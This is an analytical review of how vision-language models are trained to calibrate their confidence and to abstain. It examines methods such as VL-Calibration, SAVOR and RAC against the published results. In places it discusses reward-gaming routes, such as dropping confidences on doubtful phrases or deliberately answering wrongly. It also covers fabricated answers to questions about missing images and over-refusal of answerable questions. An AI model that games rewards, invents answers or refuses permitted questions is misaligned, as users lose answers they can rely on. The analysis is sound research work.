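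One way to test whether a model's confidence depends on the image is to remove the image. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) does this with DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems. Before any calibration training, Qwen3-VL-4B stated an average confidence of 0.93 with the images and 0.70 without them. After training with the RLCR reward, the figures were 0.94 and 0.53. So a reward on answer confidence alone made the model more sensitive to a missing image, but its average confidence was still above 0.5 on problems it couldn't see. With the paper's own method, the figures were 0.83 and 0.22.

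### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

A wrong answer to a geometry problem may come from misreading the diagram or from a mistake in the algebra. VL-Calibration therefore has the model describe the image, reason from the description, answer, and then give two scores from 0 to 10, one for the description and one for the reasoning. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, these are the visual confidence v and the reasoning confidence r. Their harmonic mean is the answer confidence:

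c = 2vr / (v + r)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. With v = 0.2 and r = 1.0, it is 0.33, while the ordinary average is 0.6. It differs from the chance that both steps are right. If each step had a 0.8 chance of being right, the chance of both being right would be 0.64, but the harmonic mean would be 0.8 (our calculation). Training pushes the combined number toward the answer's accuracy, so v and r can't be read separately as the chance that each step is right.

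The reward, with a = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, is

a − 2(c − a)² − 0.4(v − s)².

The last term needs a target s for the visual confidence, and the training data has no labels for whether a description is right. Xiao and colleagues compute one from the model's own behaviour:

1. They hide a random 80% of the image patches and measure how much the model's probabilities for each word of its description change. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
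2. They measure the entropy of the probabilities with the full image. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one word.
3. They take the logarithm of the divergence divided by the entropy, compare it with the other outputs in the training batch, and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.9 with the full image and 0.3 with the masked one. Counting all other words as one alternative, we calculate a divergence of 0.79, an entropy of 0.33, and a log ratio of divergence to entropy of about 0.9. If "surfboard" has a probability of 0.9 with the full image and 0.85 with the masked one, its log ratio is about −3.4. The entropy is the same for both words, but only "blue" depends strongly on the image.

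This method should catch words that come from the language prior, but it is less suited to catching misreadings of the image. If sunset light makes a blue umbrella look red, "red" depends on the image just as strongly as "blue" would, so it gets a high score. To test the score, Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge 1,500 image descriptions by the untrained 4B model. The score separated correct from incorrect descriptions with an AUROC of 0.746, which is useful but far from a true label.

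The target is also relative to the batch average. A description one standard deviation above that average gets a target of 0.73, and one equally far below gets 0.27, whether the photographs in the batch are sharp or blurred (our calculation). So a visual confidence of 0.73 doesn't mean that 73% of such descriptions are right.

Finally, VL-Calibration adjusts the penalty for individual words in rollouts that do worse than their group. It increases the penalty by up to 10% for the words in the description that have the lowest visual certainty, and reduces it by up to 10% for those that have the highest.

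### What VL-Calibration gained

Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and tested on 13 benchmarks, most of them in mathematics or science. Their strongest baseline was RLCR, which they retrained on the same data.

| Model and training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Best baseline | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
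| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| Best baseline | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

On InternVL3.5-4B, a model from a different family, VL-Calibration raised AUROC from RLCR's 0.649 to 0.701 and halved ECE to 0.103. The AUROC gain matters most, since a low ECE doesn't guarantee a high AUROC. Accuracy did not improve everywhere. On MathVista, the 4B model scored 73.0%, compared with 77.2% for the best baseline.

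None of the 13 benchmarks is a standard hallucination test such as POPE or AMBER. The closest is a counting benchmark built from artificial scenes, which the paper lists as CLEVR. On this benchmark, the 8B model's AUROC was 0.723, compared with 0.495 for the best baseline, while accuracy was nearly the same, at 94.0% and 93.5%. This is some evidence that the method improves the model's confidence estimates for what it sees. However, the researchers still found that visual hallucination was the most common cause of wrong answers given with high confidence.

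The weight of 2 on the squared penalty is twice the safe limit derived in the previous section, so in principle the model could earn more reward by deliberately giving wrong answers. The results show no sign of this. On MathVision, the 4B model answered 48.3% of questions correctly, compared with 44.0% for the best baseline.

Removing parts of the method on the 4B model shows which ones helped:

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
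|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, one confidence | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two confidences, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Visual target from entropy only | 68.8% | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Visual target from masking only | 70.9% | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Visual target from both | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Both, with adjusted penalties on words | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Asking for two numbers didn't help by itself. The visual target reduced ECE, but entropy alone reduced it as much as entropy and masking together. Entropy doesn't measure whether the model depends on the image. The evidence for masking is that accuracy and AUROC were both higher when it was combined with entropy. Xiao and colleagues also found that training was unstable with either signal alone.

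The amount of masking made a large difference. Hiding 20% of the patches gave an accuracy of 65.0% and an ECE of 0.188, both worse than RLCR. Hiding all of them gave an ECE of 0.142. Blurring the image (ECE 0.105) or adding noise (ECE 0.110) worked nearly as well as hiding 80%.

### Some untrained baselines don't add up

On CLEVR, the untrained 8B model was right 91.0% of the time but had an ECE of 0.332. Overconfidence alone can't explain an ECE that high, because it can't push ECE above the error rate, which was 0.090. ECE exceeds the error rate on six of the 13 benchmarks for the 8B baseline and on two for the 4B baseline.

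Either the untrained models were badly underconfident, or the scoring added to the error. An untrained model may often leave out the confidence fields, and Xiao and colleagues don't explain how they scored such outputs. If they counted a missing confidence as 0 and every other confidence was 1.0, an ECE of 0.332 on CLEVR would require about 30% of the outputs to lack the field (our calculation).

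Another baseline is impossible as printed. On Geo3K, a set of geometry problems, the untrained 4B model has an accuracy of 0.514, an AUROC of 0.504 and an ECE of 0.773. ECE can't exceed the average gap between confidence and outcome. The average confidence of wrong answers can exceed that of right answers by at most 1 − AUROC. Together, these limits imply that when accuracy is above one half,

ECE ≤ accuracy + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − AUROC),

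which is 0.755 here (our derivation). The three figures therefore can't describe the same set of answers and confidences. The paper's text also gives the 8B model's average ECE before training as 0.204, while its table gives 0.401.

The improvement over the best trained baseline, from an ECE of about 0.17 to between 0.07 and 0.10, is better supported than the larger improvement from 0.4, because that baseline's ECE exceeds its error rate only on CLEVR, by 0.004.

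### Ranking answers and degrading images

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, replace the squared penalty with comparisons. Their method, RAC, compares each right rollout with each wrong rollout for the same prompt and applies the loss

max(0, 0.05 − (c_right − c_wrong)).

If the right answer has a confidence of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.9, the loss is 0.35. If the right answer's confidence is at least 0.05 higher than the wrong one's, the loss is zero. Since both rollouts answer the same question, estimating how hard that type of question is does not help a model lower the loss.

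The ranking loss has two limitations, though. It doesn't constrain the level of confidence, so 0.99 for right answers and 0.94 for wrong ones satisfies it completely. It also needs both right and wrong rollouts to compare. If the language prior leads all eight rollouts to report a surfboard that isn't there, the loss is zero.

A second loss compares a clean image with a damaged copy:

max(0, c_damaged − c_clean + m + αs)

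Here, s is the severity of the damage, from 0 to 1, and m and α set how far confidence must fall. There are eight kinds of damage, including noise, fog, low contrast and heavy JPEG compression. Cui and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice questions, using mostly mild damage, and tested them on six multiple-choice benchmarks. "Severe" below means the average over the three highest levels of damage.

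| Model and training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, severe | ECE, clean | ECE, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B, accuracy-only | 43.7% | 43.6% | 0.354 | 0.364 |
| With image comparison | 52.9% | 50.9% | 0.350 | 0.369 |
| With ranking | 56.6% | 54.5% | 0.320 | 0.350 |
| With both | 55.2% | 53.3% | 0.303 | 0.320 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy-only | 52.7% | 50.0% | 0.319 | 0.342 |
| With image comparison | 51.9% | 49.5% | 0.295 | 0.317 |
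| With ranking | 55.7% | 53.0% | 0.329 | 0.352 |
| With both | 59.0% | 56.8% | 0.287 | 0.302 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy-only | 63.0% | 61.8% | 0.323 | 0.340 |
| With image comparison | 62.3% | 61.2% | 0.299 | 0.314 |
| With ranking | 66.0% | 64.8% | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| With both | 64.3% | 62.4% | 0.270 | 0.294 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that ranking improves accuracy while the image comparison improves calibration. The results for the two Qwen models fit this conclusion, but on InternVL the image comparison raised accuracy by about eight points on average and left ECE almost unchanged, while ranking lowered ECE. All three models were best calibrated with both losses, but an ECE near 0.3 is still very large. The experiments don't include RLCR or another squared penalty, so they can't show whether comparisons work better than squared penalties.

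A more basic problem is that forcing confidence to fall more than accuracy does rewards the model for becoming underconfident on damaged images. Severe damage lowered the 7B model's accuracy by only 1.2 points, from 63.0% to 61.8%, perhaps because the images were still readable or because the model was answering largely from the text. Either way, a calibrated model should lower its confidence by only about one point.

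Confidence may not have dropped on damaged images. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By our calculation, this sum for the 7B model trained with both losses is 0.913 on clean images and 0.918 on severely damaged ones. After accuracy-only training, it is 0.953 and 0.958. For the other two models trained with both losses, the sum also changes by less than 0.01 between clean and severely damaged images. On this reading, RAC made the 7B model somewhat less confident on clean and damaged images alike, but did not make its confidence depend on image quality.

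When Cui and colleagues trained the 7B model with only one level of image damage, mild damage gave the best calibration at every test level, and heavy damage made calibration worse throughout. Raising the weight of the image comparison from 0.3 to 0.4 reduced accuracy to 58.9%.

### Rewarding a reaction to the image

Du, Wang and colleagues, in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, reward the reaction to a damaged image directly. Their method is called confidence-driven reinforcement learning (CDRL). Its confidence comes from the probabilities of the output tokens, and the model never states a number. The reward for an answer adds two terms to the usual ones for accuracy and format:

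α tanh(βΔC) + (2a − 1)C

ΔC is the confidence with the original image minus the confidence with a noisy one, and the tanh function limits how much a large gap can add to the reward. The second term adds the rescaled confidence C when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong.

If C lies between 0 and 1, the second term equals a − |C − a|, which is a point for a correct answer minus the absolute difference between confidence and outcome (our derivation). As the previous section showed, penalising this difference favours extreme confidence. CDRL's reward can therefore teach a model to distinguish answers that are likely to be correct from those that are not, but it can't teach the model how likely each answer is to be correct.

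The results fit this analysis. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,936 questions, adding noise to the parts of each image that another model, CLIP, marked as relevant. On the MathVision benchmark, noise lowered the model's confidence by 0.32 before training and 1.39 after, on a scale where typical values are around 16. The change in confidence when part of the image was hidden grew from 0.24 to 1.13. Although both effects more than quadrupled, the model remained almost as badly calibrated on the original images, with ECE improving only from 64.6% to 62.2% and AUROC from 54.8% to 59.4%.

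The training alone raised accuracy on MathVision from 23.0% to 26.4%. The whole gain came from multiple-choice questions, while accuracy on open questions fell from 24.2% to 18.5%. The paper's headline accuracy of 42.4% also depends on a test-time procedure that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In *VES-RFT*, from the same conference, Hou, Li and colleagues measure how uncertain the model is about a decision with and without the image, and reward the reduction in uncertainty. According to the *Supplementary Materials for VES-RFT* (2026), the method reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly for a POPE question. For a caption, it estimates a probability for each of COCO's 80 kinds of object. A second reward of equal weight is based on how well the answer or the objects mentioned match the annotations.

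The check on correctness is essential because a reward for reducing uncertainty alone would favor confidence even when it isn't justified. Suppose the language prior gives a 90% chance of a surfboard on any beach, and the photograph is too blurred to tell. A well-calibrated model would move from 90% toward 50% given the image. At 50%, its entropy would have risen from 0.47 to 1 bit, so the measured benefit of the image would be negative (our calculation), even though the image had corrected an unfounded belief.

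VES-RFT reduced hallucination. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE accuracy rose from 82.0% to 87.0%, and the share of captions with an invented object fell by 12.8 points. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, POPE accuracy rose from 84.8% to 88.9%. The F1 reported for the untrained Qwen model, 70.9%, doesn't fit its accuracy, since we calculate that 84.8% accuracy on a balanced test implies an F1 of at least 82%. On blurred and partly hidden images, the trained models were still more accurate than the untrained ones, but both lost about the same amount of accuracy, between 11 and 12 points. The supplement's evaluation measures cover accuracy, hallucination and caption quality, but not calibration. The results are therefore evidence that rewarding use of the image can reduce false claims, but they don't show how it affects confidence.

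### Does depending on the image mean the answer is in it?

All these methods damage or remove the image and treat a resulting change in the model's output as a sign that the image supports the answer. But the output can depend on an image that doesn't contain the answer. For example, if fur covers the writing on a dog's collar, a model asked to read it may use other details in the image and still have to guess.

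Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, tested how often visual dependence and answerability go together. They gave InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model, 2,000 questions without further training. Half of the questions were unanswerable. The questions came from a dataset whose makers had altered the wording or the image, for example by masking part of the picture. For each question, the researchers located the relevant object, painted over it, and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell.

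The model clearly depended on the relevant objects. Covering them lowered its confidence by 0.143 on average, while covering a random area of the same size lowered it by 0.026. But the size of the drop was no better than chance at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, with an AUROC of 0.5004. The model's ordinary confidence reached only 0.539, and no other signal tested exceeded 0.543.

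Kim and colleagues found a valid object to cover in only 54.7% of cases and recorded no drop in the rest, which pulls the AUROC toward 0.5. This could hide a weak signal but probably not a strong one. If objects were found equally often for both kinds of question, an AUROC of 0.60 among the covered cases would still give about 0.53 overall (our calculation). The larger limitation is that they studied only one model, which had not been trained to link its confidence to correctness. A model with that training might behave differently.

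The result is still a reason to choose the training signal carefully. Sensitivity to the image can show that an answer didn't come from the language prior alone, but not that the image contains enough evidence, so training also needs a reward for correctness. VL-Calibration gives its image-based target a small weight alongside a squared penalty on correctness, which may be why it calibrates much better than CDRL, but the two papers differ in too many other ways to be sure.

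### A confidence for each phrase

The methods so far produce one confidence for an answer, or two. A caption can contain a dozen claims, and a reader needs to know which of them to doubt. SAVOR's span confidences are meant for this. The span reward is

−(1/M) Σ (c_m − v_m)²,

where M is the number of phrases, c_m the confidence in phrase m, and v_m is 1 if the image supports the phrase and 0 if it doesn't.

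Take the photograph of two dogs under a blue umbrella on a beach, and a caption that mentions a beach, three dogs and a surfboard:

| Phrase | Supported | Penalty at stated confidence | Penalty at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "beach" | yes | 0.01 (stated 0.9) | 0.01 |
| "three dogs" | no | 0.36 (stated 0.6) | 0.81 |
| "surfboard" | no | 0.04 (stated 0.2) | 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.137 | 0.543 |

SAVOR gives the span reward a weight of 0.2, so the first set of confidences lowers the model's reward by 0.027 and the second by 0.109. The difference of 0.08 is small compared with the full point for a correct answer, but it can determine which of two otherwise equally good captions earns the higher reward.

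The reward can also change what the model writes. If a phrase has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the average penalty is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. When the count is uncertain, the model can avoid the penalty by writing "dogs" instead of "three dogs", which makes the caption less specific but more often true.

The model could also earn this reward without becoming better calibrated, because it chooses which phrases get a confidence and the printed formula has no penalty for leaving one out. If the model kept "three dogs" in the caption but omitted its confidence, the average penalty would fall from 0.137 to 0.025 (our calculation). Adding confidences to obvious things, such as the sky, would also lower the average. Ding and colleagues don't report what share of the checkable phrases received a confidence, which would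 show whether this happened.

GRPO computes one advantage for the whole rollout, so it reinforces or discourages the high confidence in "three dogs" and the low confidence in "surfboard" together. The model can learn to treat them differently only from many rollouts in which they vary.

### Where the labels come from

The span reward is only as accurate as v_m, which Ding and colleagues take from the training data's annotations, lists of the objects in an image, text recognized in the image, or simple automatic methods for locating a phrase. A list of objects can show whether there is a surfboard, but it may not show whether the umbrella is blue or the dogs are under it. If the list omits a real sandcastle, the reward trains the model to be less confident about an object it identified correctly.

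Around 90,000 of the 100,000 training prompts came from general question-answering datasets, and the other 10,000 came from two datasets about hallucination. The paper doesn't report what share of the phrases each method labelled or how accurate the labels were.

Removing span confidence from SAVOR had these effects on InternVL3-8B:

| Version | POPE F1 | AMBER F1 | MMHal-Bench score | ECE of answer confidence |
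|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAVOR | 92.4% | 80.5% | 4.85 | 0.085 |
| Without span confidence | 92.2% | 77.4% | 4.73 | 0.096 |

The POPE score hardly changed, as one would expect for yes/no questions about a single object. The AMBER score fell by 3.1 points, more than in any other ablation. Ding and colleagues conclude that span confidence matters most for generated text.

That conclusion is tentative because AMBER's standard F1 is calculated from its yes/no questions, while its captions are scored with CHAIR and Cover. Ding and colleagues describe their F1 as a measure of generated text but don't define it. If it is the standard F1, the ablation shows a benefit on yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations, but provides little evidence about captions. The ablation doesn't include CHAIR, which would have tested captions directly. It also removes the span numbers and their reward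 together, so the benefit might come from making the model list its claims rather than from rewarding accurate confidence in them.

All the calibration figures for SAVOR measure answer confidence. There is no ECE, Brier score or AUROC for span confidence, so it is unknown whether phrases with a span confidence of 0.2 are wrong four times in five.

### A separate detector for false phrases

The alternative is to leave the captioning model unchanged and have a second system mark its doubtful phrases. *SpanCalib-VLM* (Abebe and Moslem, 2026) describes such a system, built for a shared task in which systems mark the false parts of a model's response and give each a probability. The correct probability is the share of human annotators who marked that part. These human labels are closer to what a reader wants than SAVOR's automatic ones, and the detector can check any model's output.

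The detector has two components. One is a tagger that reads the response along with features of the image and assigns a probability to each token, trained with a squared error against the annotators' agreement. The other is Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned to list false phrases. The final score for each character is

0.55 × the tagger's probability + 0.45 if Qwen listed the phrase.

A listed phrase therefore always scores at least 0.45, even if the tagger rates it as almost certainly true, and an unlisted phrase never scores above 0.55 (our calculation). The score can rank phrases, but it isn't a calibrated probability. The task didn't require calibration because it measured the correlation between scores and annotator agreement, which doesn't depend on the level of the scores.

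On the English validation set, the correlation was 0.413, and the marked text overlapped with the annotators' by 39.1%. On the hidden test set, these figures fell to 0.321 and 25.5%, while the organizers' baseline scored 0.155 and 15.5%. For validation responses that contained a false phrase, the overlap was only 19.6%. Marking false phrases exactly remains difficult, even for a system built only for that task.

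The tagger alone had a correlation of 0.369 with the image as input and 0.368 without it. The image helped it locate false phrases, raising the overlap on responses with errors from 11.5% to 15.5%, but did almost nothing to improve its confidence estimates. The tagger had mostly learned which kinds of phrase tend to be false. Abebe and Moslem acknowledge that it relies on surface patterns in the text and sometimes flags elaborate but accurate descriptions. Answer-level rewards allow the same shortcut, and SAVOR's spans have not been tested for it. A simple first test would be to remove the image and check whether the confidence in "surfboard" falls.

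## When should a model decline to answer, and how is that trained?

A model that can state how likely it is to be right still needs a rule for what to do when that likelihood is low. One option is abstention, where the model declines to answer because the evidence is too weak, for example by writing "I am not sure".

### Two reasons to decline

Nothing in the beach photograph shows what the larger dog is called, so every model should decline to answer that question. The picture may well show how many boats are on the horizon, so a model should answer that question unless it often miscounts small objects.

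Kim and colleagues separate answerability, which is whether the evidence supports a valid answer, from the reliability of a model's prediction. An annotator can label answerability once because it depends only on the picture and the question. Reliability also depends on the model, so its labels can go out of date during training. A closer look or a stronger model may fix an unreliable answer, but an unanswerable question, such as what the dog in a photo is called, can only be resolved with new information.

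A calibrated model's confidence should be low in both cases, since an invented name will almost never be right. But a model is unlikely to learn this unless its training data include unanswerable questions.

Some requests are only partly answerable, such as "What are the dogs called, and what colour is the umbrella?" *Knowing What Not to Answer* introduces a benchmark for these requests, where the model should answer one part and decline the other. A fixed reply such as "I am not sure" would leave the answerable part unanswered.

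### Models rarely decline unprompted

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built MM-AQA, a set of 2,079 questions about images and documents, about half of them unanswerable. They made the unanswerable questions from answerable ones by removing or spoiling the evidence, for example by masking part of a diagram, hiding a page of a document, or rewriting a question to ask for something the source doesn't contain. They had two vision-language models check each altered question and rejected it if both could still justify an answer. Human annotators checked a sample.

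The table covers the 553 questions taken from MMMU, a benchmark of university-level problems. Each cell gives the model's accuracy on answerable questions, followed by the share of unanswerable questions it declined to answer. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones have since outperformed them.

| Set-up | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 68.3% / 4.9% | 60.7% / 1.2% | 50.0% / 4.0% |
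| Also asked for a confidence from 1 to 5 | 62.8% / 39.0% | 57.7% / 26.6% | 49.0% / 8.3% |
| Warned about the consequences of errors | 61.8% / 37.2% | 59.7% / 41.7% | 47.3% / 18.2% |
| Ordinary prompt, with a second agent checking | 53.6% / 61.7% | 38.2% / 82.9% | 36.0% / 56.2% |

With an ordinary prompt, Claude declined on about three of some 250 unanswerable questions (our calculation). Asking for step-by-step reasoning left the rate of declining below 5% for all three models. Asking for a confidence score had a much larger effect on GPT-5 and Claude, which suggests that these models had some information about their own uncertainty that they didn't use by default.

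The checking agent made the models decline far more often, but not very selectively. We calculate from the published rates that Claude with a checker declined on about half of the answerable questions. No set-up exceeded 65% on both measures. Madhusudhan and colleagues also found that models tend to abstain when evidence is absent, but try to reconcile evidence that is degraded or contradictory. They conclude that models need training in abstention rather than better prompts or more agents. That is reasonable to infer because the alternatives failed, but they did not test such training.

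### Tests with the image removed

Removing the image should be the easiest test of abstention, because the model only has to notice that it is missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports such a test on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. With every image removed, OpenAI's earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI says reasoning models may learn to be overconfident because overconfidence earns a high reward in training. Rewards based only on accuracy create this incentive.

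The improvement didn't fully carry over to the next models. In its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI says it initially found GPT-5.2 Thinking more likely than its predecessors to invent answers about missing images. This was partly because some prompts had strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", and the model made up a number rather than break the format. OpenAI has continued to test later models, including GPT-5.4, for deceptive behaviours.

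Open models have the same weakness. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) tested four of them on 1,300 questions without the images. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused. Gemma-4-31B refused all 300 questions about consistency between views and 293 of 300 about spatial reasoning, but only 21 of 700 about counting. So a model can refuse one kind of question when the image is missing and still answer another. Perhaps models are more likely to give a number when the question asks for one, as in OpenAI's test.

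*Mirage Probes* (2026) uses the term "mirage behaviour" for a model giving an answer that appears to rest on an image when there is none. Some benchmarks may reward this behaviour. The technology news site The Decoder describes a study in which models scored higher when they answered as if an image were present than when they were told to guess. If training questions can be answered from the text alone, an accuracy reward also reinforces answers that don't use the image.

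Models also tend to underestimate how much a missing input matters. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, asked ten vision-language models whether restoring the missing image or text would change their answers, and then restored it. The answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 settings. The median rate of actual change reached 70.1% on one task, while the median predicted rate never exceeded 9.6%.

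### Teaching refusal with instructions and examples

Most of the 28 models tested on *MoHoBench* (2025), a set of more than 12,000 visual questions that can't be answered from the image, failed to refuse when they should have. The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may decline. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) used MoHoBench to compare instructions with several kinds of training, on a test set of 900 questions about 176 images.

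Without an instruction, InternVL3-2B refused 13.9% of the questions, InternVL3-8B 26.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 34.7%. Adding an instruction before the question to refuse if the image gave too little evidence raised these rates to 40.9%, 65.4% and 65.0%. Moving the same instruction after the question lowered refusal by about eight percentage points in both InternVL models and raised it by 15 points in Qwen. Across all the instructions tested, moving the instruction changed whether the model answered or refused on 14% to 24% of questions. The image and question were the same each time, so many of these refusals depended on the prompt as well as the evidence.

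*VirtueBench* (2026) found a similar dependence on the prompt for questions about long videos. Qwen3-VL models correctly refused to answer much less often when the prompt no longer asked for honesty.

Suresh and colleagues then compared models trained with 10,000 examples. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good replies. DPO trains it on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better, and ORPO and SimPO are variants of DPO that don't use a reference copy of the model. The table shows how often each model refused without an instruction. The figure in brackets is the highest rate of replies that both refused and attempted an answer, with or without the instruction.

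| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% (1.8%) | 26.6% (2.4%) | 34.7% (5.3%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.7% (30.8%) | 90.3% (22.8%) | 94.9% (17.7%) |
| DPO | 40.4% (6.3%) | 31.1% (2.1%) | 88.7% (24.1%) |
| ORPO | 83.9% (33.2%) | 87.3% (13.4%) | 94.2% (22.3%) |
| SimPO | 20.0% (2.8%) | 27.7% (3.2%) | 38.9% (7.9%) |

A mixed reply combines an abstention with a hallucinated answer, for example, "The photograph doesn't show the dog's name, but it is Max." With ORPO, up to a third of the smallest model's replies were mixed. Training had taught the model to produce the words of a refusal without reliably stopping it from answering. The main increases in refusal remained when Suresh and colleagues excluded the mixed replies. DPO's effect ranged from under five points on InternVL3-8B to 54 points on Qwen.

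All 900 questions were unanswerable, so these refusal rates don't measure how well the models distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones. About a third of the questions were subjective or philosophical, which a model may learn to recognize from the wording alone. To check for excessive refusal, Suresh and colleagues asked each model to describe the image, and none refused. Accuracy on MMMU didn't change detectably either. But describing an image is an easy task, and a model could pass the description check while refusing many specific questions about small or partly hidden objects.

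*Dr. No* (2026) tested a prompt instruction to reply "unanswerable" whenever the image can't settle a question. On a benchmark that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, accuracy rose substantially on the unanswerable ones but collapsed on the answerable ones.

### When does answering pay?

Reinforcement learning can put a price on each outcome instead of giving the model refusals to copy. Suppose a right answer earns r, a wrong answer earns w and declining earns s. An answer with chance p of being right earns pr + (1 − p)w on average, which is more than s only when

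p > (s − w) / (r − w).

We derived this ourselves, and it covers most rewards in use. With r = 1, s = 0 and w = −t/(1 − t), the right-hand side equals t, which gives the exam rule of Kalai and colleagues.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the same rule with a penalty of λ for an error, which puts the threshold at λ/(1 + λ). It suggests λ = 1 for homework help, so that the model answers when it is more likely right than wrong. For medical diagnosis it suggests λ = 100, which requires a 99% chance of being right.

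The rule needs no labels for unanswerable questions if wrong answers are penalized, because any answer to such a question is wrong. Other methods use labels. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) trains a model to draw a box around a described object, such as "the red umbrella", or to reply "None" if the image doesn't contain it. The model loses one point for a false "None", so when the object exists, even a badly placed box scores better than refusing. When the object is absent, only "None" earns a reward. This helps defend against false premises, but "None" is a correct answer that the image supports, so the task doesn't teach the model what to do when it can't tell.

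Reinforcement learning aimed specifically at reliable visual answers is recent. Jian, Wu and colleagues presented *To Answer or Not to Answer?*, a paper on reliability-oriented reinforcement learning for vision-language models, at EMNLP in October 2026. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) cites this paper.

### SAVOR's reward for abstaining

Ding and colleagues allow a SAVOR model to reply "I am not sure." They have no labels for unanswerable questions, so they use the eight rollouts for each prompt to decide whether abstaining was right. An abstention scores +0.5 if most rollouts are wrong and accuracy is below 0.4, and −0.3 otherwise. The abstention term has a weight of 0.5 in the total reward, so abstaining contributes +0.25 or −0.15.

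If a model's stated confidence equals its probability p of being correct, its answer receives an average reward of p² from the accuracy and calibration terms. We derived the comparison below, leaving out the small terms for spans and length and assuming that an abstention incurs no calibration penalty, for example because the model states a confidence of 0.

| Chance of being right | Honest answer earns | Abstaining earns, if group accuracy equals that chance | Better choice |
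|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | +0.25 | abstain |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.15 | answer |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | −0.15 | answer |

The better choice switches from abstaining to answering at p = 0.4, where the reward for abstaining drops suddenly. In practice the switch is less sharp, because eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of p. Suppose one rollout abstains, the other seven answer, and the abstention counts as wrong. Group accuracy is then below 0.4 if at most three of the seven answers are right. At p = 0.45 this happens 61% of the time, so the average reward for abstaining is 0.09, still less than the 0.20 for answering. The two average rewards are equal at a p of about 0.38 (our calculation).

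Ding and colleagues call a prompt "intrinsically uncertain" when its group fails in this way, but the test measures how reliably the model answers, not whether the question can be answered. If the picture of the boats is clear and the model can't count them, most rollouts fail and abstaining earns the bonus. The test can also penalise abstaining when the image doesn't show the answer. Suppose a question asks the colour of a surfboard that a towel covers, and the dataset's answer is "white". If the language prior makes most rollouts guess "white", group accuracy is high and the model loses reward for abstaining.

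The reward also can't teach abstention where the model never tries it. If all eight rollouts confidently report a surfboard that isn't there, none earns the bonus for abstaining, so training has no abstention to reinforce.

### Does an abstention count as a wrong answer?

The reward for abstaining depends on how the scorer counts abstentions when it computes group accuracy. Suppose five rollouts abstain and three answer correctly. If abstentions count as wrong, accuracy is 3/8 = 0.375, below 0.4, so each abstention earns +0.25 even though every rollout that answered was correct. If abstentions are excluded, accuracy is 3/3 and each abstention earns −0.15.

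The paper doesn't state whether abstentions count as wrong, but that is the more natural reading, because only correct answers earn the accuracy reward and "I am not sure." would not match the expected answer to an ordinary question.

On that reading, the damage is limited as long as some rollouts still answer. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, far more than the 0.25 for abstaining. In the example with five abstentions, the unwarranted bonus doesn't change the update. If the three right answers earn the same reward, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +1.29 and each abstention −0.77, whether abstaining earns +0.25 or −0.15 (our derivation).

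The bonus does matter when a group also contains errors. Suppose a group has three right answers and one wrong answer, all with a confidence of 0.9, and four abstentions. Group accuracy is again 0.375, although three of the four attempts succeeded. Each abstention has an advantage of −0.25 with the bonus, compared with −0.53 with the penalty, so the bonus roughly halves the pressure to answer (our calculation).

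Abstention can also reinforce itself. Once five of the eight rollouts abstain, accuracy can't exceed 0.375, so the bonus is guaranteed however easy the question is. Abstaining then earns a higher reward than an honest answer whenever p² is below 0.25, which raises the break-even p from about 0.38 to 0.5.

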